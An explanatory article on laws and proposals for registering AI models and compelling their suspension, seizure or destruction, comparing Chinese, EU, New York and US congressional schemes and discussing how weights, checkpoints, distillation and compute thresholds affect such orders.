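# Government Registration and Compelled Destruction of AI Models

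## What a model consists of, and what registering or destroying it means

An artificial intelligence model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers acquired in training rather than rules written by a programmer. Some laws and bills would require developers to enter themselves or their models in a government register and file information with it. Others would let an authority order a developer to switch off, hand over or erase a model. Most of these laws and bills target frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Legislators usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

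The two powers have separate origins. Compelled destruction began in American consumer protection, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the deletion of algorithms built on unlawfully collected Facebook data in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, as the law firm Mintz recounts in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly called for a national register in July 2023 in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, arguing that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. The two powers are now connected because an authority must know who holds a model before it can halt or erase it.

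### Weights, data, code and service

A training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each of the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with the next example. For a large language model, the examples total trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes them in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) as the values that determine what output a model gives for a given input.

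People use "model" loosely for several things associated with the weights, and a legal order that names the wrong one will not apply to what it was meant to cover.

The training data is the text, images or other material that the examples came from. The model runs without this data after training, so if a developer deletes all of it, the model will still answer as before and will sometimes reproduce passages it has memorised.

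The code sets out the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. The code is short compared with the weights, and for many models it is public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes weights combined with architecture as the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

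Most users reach a model through a hosted service, which consists of data centres, accounts, filters and logs built around the weights. They send prompts over the internet and receive replies, but never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. A company can close the service in an afternoon and still possess the full model.

### A file of about a terabyte

Once training ends, the weights are ordinary computer files, and not unmanageably large ones. Take a model with a trillion parameters (a parameter is one number among the weights) and store each in 8 bits, which is one byte:

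1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

An ordinary portable hard drive can hold that much, but running a model is much harder than storing it. To answer users at a reasonable speed, an operator has to load the weights into the memory of many specialised chips at once. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are therefore more likely to depend on commercial data centres, and that size and use affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

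Like any digital file, a set of weights can be copied without loss, and nothing distinguishes the original from its copies. Hadfield and colleagues point out that companies handling nuclear materials and laboratories handling dangerous pathogens already register with the government. The comparison with nuclear materials weakens when it comes to destruction, because destroying half of a uranium stock leaves only half the uranium, while erasing ninety-nine of a hundred copies of a model still leaves the holder of the last copy with the whole model.

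The developer itself will hold many copies. Training a large model takes weeks or months and hardware fails during that time, so engineers save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, a little less trained than the next, and training can resume from any of them. A developer that erases the released version of a model but keeps a checkpoint from the last days of training has lost almost nothing. NTIA counts the weights of checkpoints and fine-tuned versions among a model's weights. An order that says only "the model" leaves room for argument about whether it covers either.

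### Hosted models, open-weight models and derivatives

How far copies of a model have spread depends mostly on how the developer released it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). The copies are on machines the developer owns or rents, or with a few partners it has chosen. The developer can monitor how people use the model, block an account, or shut down the service entirely.

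With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on a private or rented machine. NTIA gives weight to the advantages of this: a hospital or a bank can use such a model without sending its data to the developer, and researchers with modest budgets can study and adapt it. But the developer cannot withdraw access or see what users do. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can still share them in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to remove.

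Some arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or publish a base model and keep the improved version it sells private. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe a particular set of weights on a particular date, and one product family may include both.

NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. An order issued that late can still work for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it reaches only the developer and anyone else the authority can identify.

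People can also make new models, called derivative models, from existing ones. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, such as text in another language, and can also remove safeguards that the developer built in. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the terabyte above shrinks to half a terabyte at 4 bits. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. The last three need no new data, and all four cost far less than training a model from scratch.

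A developer can also distil a trained model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The new model has part of the old one's ability but none of its weights, and it may have a different architecture. Distillation doesn't require access to the old model's weights, so outsiders can distil a hosted model. Harvard Law Review reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories do this. A fine-tuned copy is plainly a descendant of its parent, but the drafter of an order has to decide whether a distilled model legally counts as one too. That decision determines how many other companies the order may affect.

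### From registration to destruction

Government acts against a model differ in what they leave behind. The table runs from the mildest to the severest.

| Act | What the authority does | What the developer still holds | Can the authority undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Records who has a model and facts about it | Everything | Yes, though it cannot unlearn what the developer disclosed |
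| Licence | Permits or refuses training, possession or release | After a refusal of release: the weights, data and code | Yes, by granting permission |
| Suspension | Stops the running of a model or access to it | Weights, data, code and logs | Yes, usually fast |
| Recall | Takes a model off the market and retrieves it from those supplied | Its own copies | Yes, by allowing supply again |
| Seizure | Takes the weights into government custody | Data, code and know-how | Yes, while the custodian keeps the files intact |
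| Destruction | Has every copy erased that the addressee holds or controls | Data and code, unless the order covers them | No |

Registration on its own only gives the government information. Hadfield and colleagues proposed leaving both the models and the data files with their developers, and treated licensing as a possible later step. But if a statute forbids anyone to use an unregistered model and lets the registrar remove a model from the register, the registrar has something close to a licensing power.

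A licence requirement makes people get permission before they act, so its effect depends on which act it covers. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). A developer refused approval to deploy a model could still keep its weights, but a holder refused permission to *possess* one could comply only by getting rid of it. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but close reading, Del Schlangen points out that the same bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six listed warning traits. For an existing model that shows one of these traits, such a ban amounts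 to an order to destroy it.

A government can also impose licensing without a licensing statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's AI framework, still unpublished in October 2026, as a "de facto" model licensing system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on two Anthropic models already in service. The requirement in effect suspended both models, because Anthropic withdrew them from all users.

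The clearest draft of a suspension power is the U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. After one of several listed incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The company would then have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (operating records). This would let the company restart the model if the order proved mistaken, and let investigators examine what went wrong. In writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving a service that depends on the model to an earlier version, which is possible only if someone has kept that version.

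The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It does not cover someone running a downloaded copy at home, and a stop command from the developer would not reach that copy anyway.

Recall comes from product safety law, and it fits software badly. A carmaker gets a recalled car back, but a business customer that returns a model's weights can keep an identical copy. Recall therefore depends on the customer deleting its files and on some reason to believe that it did. For a hosted model, there is nothing to retrieve, so recall only means suspending the service. An open-weight model has no list of customers to contact. Recall is most useful when a developer has supplied weights to a known number of firms under contract.

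Seizure has a similar difficulty, because a government can take a copy of a model without depriving the developer of anything. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights for evaluation, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They would keep their own copies. To seize a model completely, officials must take one copy and then remove or erase all the others, which involves most of the steps of destroying it. The closest S. 2938 comes to this is asking for policy options "including potential nationalization", in the text that congress.wiki reproduces. Unlike destruction, seizure lets officials keep the weights sealed under supervision and return them later, although a frontier model returned after two years will have lost most of its commercial value.

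Complete destruction is the only act on the list that nobody can reverse, but a developer that still has the data, code and staff can train a new model. The new weights will differ because training involves chance, but the new model will probably be about as capable. The developer loses time and money. For models of the size that the AI Kill Switch Act covers, the computing costs more than $100 million at market prices. That loss may be a sufficient remedy for a regulator who objects to how a company got its data. A regulator who fears what the model can do needs an order that also covers the data and code, or a ban on training a replacement.

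Most of the powers now in force or proposed in bills stop short of destruction. The bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan relies on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a power to block the release of models judged unsafe, which a company could challenge in federal court. A blocked developer would keep its weights. The FTC's deletion orders are an exception, but they are consumer protection measures and do not depend on a finding that a model is too capable to exist. Among the bills, the exception is the Sanders–Casar bill. According to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would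 supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". For lesser systems with dangerous capabilities, the agency would supervise the removal of the capability and leave the rest of the model in place.

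## Registers in force and in draft laws

China has required some AI service providers to file with the government since 2022. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission since August 2025, and registration in New York becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027. Two bills in Congress and two academic proposals would go further in the United States. None of these schemes requires developers to report where they keep copies of their weights.

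### China

China's scheme grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a user sees in a news or video feed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun, traces the first filing duty to provisions that took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis" (machine-made text, speech, images and video) extended the duty in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI followed that August.

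A provider must file if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The rule has no threshold for training compute or revenue, so even a small company with a public chatbot has to file. A laboratory that trains a very large model does not have to file if it uses the model only in-house.

Under the 2022 provisions, a provider has ten working days from launch to file its name, the form of its service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The provider must also carry out a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes each completed filing with a number that the provider must display. Providers of generative AI usually wait for that number before they open a service to the public, so the filing works more like a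 licence. Fines for refusing to file are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), but the regulator can also make a service suspend its updates.

China registers generative AI in two tiers. A service needs a national filing, while an application that just calls an already filed model, usually through a programming interface, needs only a registration with the local regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 applications the local registration by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert also records that the regulator's next notice, dated 13 May, added 72 filings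 and 49 registrations. These figures add up to 868 filings and 530 registrations by the end of April 2026.

Officials planning a suspension order can use the local tier to see which applications would stop working without a particular model. However, the published rules do not require providers to list their copies of a model, and a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately files nothing, because they offer no public service.

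### The European Union

The AI Act deals separately with general-purpose models and with systems, which are products built for a particular use.

The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission if the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold American legislators have chosen. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The duty also applies to providers that publish their model's weights.

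A notification must show that the model meets the threshold, though the provider may argue that the model is nevertheless harmless. The Commission publishes a list of the models, leaving out trade secrets, and can add a model itself if the provider does not notify it. The provider must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used, the release date and the methods of distribution. An official could learn from the distribution methods that anyone can download the weights, but not who has done so. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose fines and order a model's withdrawal or recall since 2 August 2026.

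This arrangement is less public than the one in the 2023 draft, which would have made developers of foundation models enter the details in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues objected that year, arguing that some commercial information deserved protection. The final Act kept the public database only for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or grades exams.

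A provider of such a system has to register before putting it on the market. The entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose, the member states where it is on sale, and its status, including whether the provider has recalled it. Most entries are public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The database has no field for the underlying model, so an official looking for registered products that depend on a suspect model would have to ask each provider.

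The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses just mentioned. The date for notification of general-purpose models did not change.

### New York

New York added registration to its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* late, through an amending bill, S 8828. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill by 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that most of the amendment brought the law closer to California's. California has no equivalent register. Its disclosure law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and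 report incidents, but not to register first. Illinois's SB 315 has the same core requirements, with annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer must register if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies covered. New York universities are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

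The compute count includes later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. But the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. On the most natural reading, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model with modest computing power stays off the register, whatever its revenue. So does a research company that has spent billions on a frontier model but has nothing to sell yet.

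No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Offering weights for download counts as deploying. The statement contains:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, and everyone who did in the past five years; for a publicly traded one, only owners of 50 per cent or more
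- a first, second and third contact person, to receive inquiries from the state

The statement does not have to name any models, and its four items are the same however many frontier models a developer has. The developer must renew it every two years, on any material change, and when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, even though none of the four items would show which model was transferred.

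The listed contents of the statement also do not include where weights are stored. The new office in the Department of Financial Services that keeps the register could add this without new legislation, because the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office also has general power to make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. A rule requiring a list of storage sites would probably be challenged as going beyond what the legislature intended, but the wording could be read to allow such a rule.

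Other duties in the act concern particular models. Before deploying one, a developer must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Every three months, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete copy of a frontier model and nobody were hurt, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell New York. For an official trying to locate copies, this omission matters more than the missing addresses, because a developer can answer questions about its own data centres later.

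The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act does not settle whether the public may see who owns each developer. It exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's freedom-of-information law, but not disclosure statements, so a journalist could at least request one.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It would also owe its unpaid share of the office's running costs, which the state divides among the registered companies. The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the act never defines that term, which could help a defendant contest a penalty. If a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document", the state attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for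 a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to file a disclosure statement may well count as such a violation. The RAISE Act contains no express power to stop an unregistered model from running.

The register is just opening. The office, known as DIGIT, launched its registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, with hiring still under way. DIGIT is also small. In September it named its deputy head, Marc Gilman, who according to 張 was its first full-time employee. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' safety frameworks.

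### Bills in Congress

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would create a federal counterpart to New York's register. PolicyRisk lists the bipartisan House bill, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as H.R. 9925. Its registration clause closely follows New York's, including the 5 and 50 per cent ownership thresholds and the three contact people. Large developers would file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and renew the filing every year. The first filing would be due a year after enactment, or 90 days after a company first qualified. As in New York, no large developer could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a filing.

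The compute threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, but the financial test is different. Over the preceding 36 months, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover companies whose revenue is far too low for New York's register. It would still not cover a laboratory with no revenue, because a developer must meet both conditions.

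The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed, which the sponsors call a public registry (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a largely favourable commentary, welcomes it as the first federal registry of frontier developers and adds that the Commerce Department would at least learn who owns them. Officials would learn something of real value about privately held laboratories, but the rest of the filing would contain little about the best-known developers that officials could not find on a company's website.

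The filing has no field for models or for copies of weights. The bill's incident rules are better than New York's because they count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it, so Commerce would at least learn that a copy had left the developer's control, and perhaps who took it.

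The penalty for operating without a filing is $10,000 a day. But the registration clause is in a section with a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. It is unclear from the bill whether the $10,000 penalty replaces the general one or is added to it. The same section lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to ensure compliance, and a court could presumably use one to stop an unregistered developer from operating its models.

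Two features would weaken the register over time. First, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model might one day need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Second, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the registrar's post, though it carries many duties, several of them due within 180 days. The bill does provide for fees to cover the cost of registration.

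The bill might also end New York's register if it passed. Representative Obernolte's office presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent differing state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill (S. 2938) from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme but would not create a register in the ordinary sense. Developers would hand over their code, data and weights only if the Energy Secretary asked for them. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. Fines would start at $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

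The bill's threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, but there is no revenue test, so the laboratory with no product would be covered. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so a company that bought a set of weights, or fine-tuned them heavily, would have the same duties as the company that trained them. Of all the texts discussed here, this definition comes closest to covering holders of models. It is unclear whether a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for paying customers would "own" it.

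The bill's list of materials does not include the location of a model's copies, but the Secretary could request any information necessary for the programme, and might argue that a plan for containing a dangerous model requires knowing where the copies are. The department would also have to draft proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which could one day show where large models run. Every set of weights handed over would be another copy to protect, and the bill has no clause on confidentiality or on who in government may see the material.

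The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would need reintroducing.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures protecting them. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location. Together, the two reports would have shown officials roughly where frontier models could be. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal review framework of June 2026 does not create a register to replace it, and the order behind that framework disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing,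 preclearance, or permitting requirement", in a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress.

### Proposals that work through customers

All the laws and bills so far put the main burden on the developer. Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 plan would also bind the developer's customers. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. Deploying an unregistered model would be unlawful, and companies, individuals and public bodies would also be barred from using its services. A customer could ask the developer for proof of registration. Developers who made deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register.

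They expected nearly every registered developer to be harmless, and thought the register would be useful largely because a company that evaded a light, confidential duty to register would give investigators a reason to look at it more closely. This is plausible for a company that sells a service, since customers and competitors know it exists. The register helps much less with a group that secretly trains or steals a model.

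The threshold they suggested shows how quickly such limits become outdated. They wanted it slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. By 2026 people could run open-weight models of that standard on a single workstation, and a register that still used the 2023 threshold would have to include many models that nobody considers dangerous.

A year later, Hadfield and Cuéllar returned to the idea with new co-authors. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes that developers register each qualifying model before public deployment and check the entry twice a year. The threshold would exclude models already deployed in September 2024 but cover the next generation. To limit paperwork, developers could group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable models in each.

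This register, unlike New York's, would list models. Each entry would give the number of parameters, the computing power used, the amount, type and origin of the training data, an outline of the architecture, the results of any safety tests, and whether the weights are open. Officials would keep the register confidential as far as practicable.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration first through third parties, who would have to verify that any frontier model they use is registered, and only second through fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover. This order makes commercial sense because a rich company can treat a fine as a running cost, but it loses its income at once if no bank, hospital or software firm may lawfully buy from it. The method is weaker against a model that has no customers, since a developer could use it internally for months without registering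 it. The duty to register arises only before public deployment, whereas New York's begins with development. Customers abroad would also be out of reach unless their own governments had the same rule.

Two items in the proposed entry relate to copies of the model, but neither lists their locations. One is general information about the hardware used for development, and the other is a description of the security protecting the model's key components. The lack of locations is a little surprising, because the proposal draws a comparison with the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories in that programme disclose which agents they handle, who has access and how they secure them, and inspectors check the answers. The proposal includes a similar security description but no list of people with access. Another of its comparisons, with company registration,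 shows how the existing filings are useful. A company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and without one there may be nobody to receive a lawsuit or an official order. The contacts in New York's register only have to answer inquiries.

### The schemes compared

The schemes differ most in their penalties for noncompliance. New York's $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers. The FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, and the Senate bill's minimum penalty comes to $365 million. The EU's maximum penalty rises with turnover and would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

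| Scheme | Who files, and threshold | What they file, and when | Who may see it | Penalty | Does the filing locate copies? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm and generative AI filings | Providers of services able to shape opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Provider, service, algorithm type and self-assessment, within 10 working days of launch (generative AI usually before) | Regulator; public sees a summary | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension of updates | No | In force |
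| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evidence of meeting the threshold, within two weeks; technical documentation on request | Commission; public list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, only methods of distribution | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses | Provider, purpose, status and countries of sale, before marketing | Mostly public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | Postponed to December 2027 under the May 2026 agreement |
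| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue | Identity, addresses, owners and contacts; renewal every two years | Public list of developers; access to the rest unsettled | $1,000 a day; possibly $1 million to $3 million per violation | No, though the office may require more information | Portal open; compulsory from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Identity, addresses, owners and contacts; renewal every year | Public list of developers | $10,000 a day; possibly up to $1 million a day | No | House bill; lapses 3 January 2027 |
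| S. 2938 | Anyone who makes, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10²⁶ operations for commerce | Code, data, weights and technical details, on request | Energy Department; no confidentiality clause | At least $1 million a day | Not listed, but the Secretary could request it | Senate bill, in committee; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Developers of models slightly above GPT-4 | Size, training methods, data and capabilities | Government only | Removal from the register at least; use of unregistered models unlawful | No | Proposal, 2023 |
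| McKernon and colleagues | Developers of models beyond the 2024 generation | Technical description, security and test results, before deployment; check twice a year | Mainly government | Customers barred from unregistered models; fines as a share of turnover | No, only general information on hardware and security | Proposal, 2024 |

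## Designing a register that could support a destruction order

An official drafting a destruction order has to know which files the order covers, who holds them and where they are. None of the schemes now in force collects all of this information, so a legislature that wants a usable power to order destruction would have to design a different kind of register.

### What to register

The simplest unit of registration is the developer, as in New York. Each company makes one filing, and the official knows where to send an order. But the official would have to describe the model from scratch in the order, and the company would know much better than the official what the description had missed.

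A register of models needs a rule for what counts as one model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was eight models when it appeared in 2020, and by 2024 McKernon and colleagues had counted at least fifty under that name. They propose grouping models into families, where a later version needs its own full entry only if it exceeds the most capable one so far by, for example, 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. For any other version, the developer reports only the name. To stop companies from putting everything in one family, all its members would need the same security and the same open or closed status.

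A register entry for a whole model family suits an order to destroy every model in that family. It is too broad when only one version is dangerous, such as one fine-tuned on virology data, and a list of names alone would not help an official tell that version from the others.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an even wider unit. They date a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and treat whatever the provider later develops from that run as the same model. This would settle most arguments about whether an order against "the model" covers a checkpoint or a compressed version. But the provider's notification does not have to list those versions, so an official would not know how many exist.

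Registering each version separately lets an authority order the destruction of one and leave the others running. The most detailed register would list every individual copy. The closest proposal to this is a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, which would require a separate permit to hold each set of weights. In *RTFB*, a long commentary on the bill, thezvi (2024) understands the reason for this requirement but worries about how many permits a company would need in ordinary business.

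It is more practical to register each version of a model under its family, along with the data centres and cloud accounts where the holder may keep it, than to list every copy. The operator of a hosted model loads the weights onto more machines when demand rises and clears them when it falls, so a list of copies would be wrong within minutes.

### What brings a model onto the register

Most drafters use training compute as the trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

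C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not New York's threshold of 10²⁶. The Commission allows a 30 per cent error in the estimate, so the true figure could be between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is still between the two thresholds.

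An official can check the declared figure against the hardware. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the example needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks. If the developer had used those chips for six months, the declared figure would leave most of the computing unexplained. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that regulators require both estimates so that they can compare them.

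Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as the example would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two, when it would fall below the European threshold as well.

Distillation weakens compute thresholds faster. Suppose another company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of answers, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the new model takes 9 × 10²³ operations. Under the guidelines, the company must also count the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that produced the answers, unless the answers are public. But it can leave out the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the original. The total is about 4.9 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold, for a model that may have much of the original's ability in the areas the answers covered.

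These effects are reasons to lower a threshold over time, but the regulator's workload is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute works best for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and suggest reviewing the figure twice a year. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement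 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator who mainly wants to study the newest models, but it creates a problem for destruction orders if older models drop off the register while copies still exist. The register should keep each entry until the holder has shown that no copies remain, even if a model of that size would no longer have to register.

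Better algorithms do not weaken a spending threshold in the same way. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would apply safety disclosure duties to any developer that, together with its affiliates, has spent $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months. A company that finds a cheaper way to train usually spends the savings on more training, so it would stay covered. But the test does not identify which of a company's models matter, and it would miss a small firm that distilled or stole a model. It is also slow, because a developer has 120 days to comply from the point when its audited accounts first show the spending. A company that passed $1 billion in January might not have audited accounts until the following spring, and could wait until that summer to comply.

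Revenue is easy to verify and spares small firms, but it has little to do with a model's capabilities. Another possible trigger is the number of users, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure. A user threshold makes sense for harms such as bias, which grow as more people rely on a model. For a destruction order, the number of users is a better guide to how much disruption the order would cause.

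Tested capability comes closest to what the authority cares about. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, a developer training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would have to test it every month, and to stop and report if the model scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark. Tests reliable enough to trigger such a duty are hard to find. McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing evaluations were inadequate and that older benchmarks had become obsolete. Developers also have a reason to want low scores, because a high score would force them to stop.

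One proposal combines several triggers. A model would have to register if it reached 10²⁶ operations, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² parameters active at once. It would also have to register at 10²³ operations if its training data came mainly from a dangerous field such as biological sequences, or if tests showed that it made dangerous work in such a field easier. The 400-billion-parameter example falls short of all three general thresholds, so it would have to register only if it met these narrower conditions.

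A register meant to support destruction would probably work best with a compute threshold and a power to add any model that other evidence shows to be dangerous. That power would be the only way to register the distilled model described above. The Commission already has such a power.

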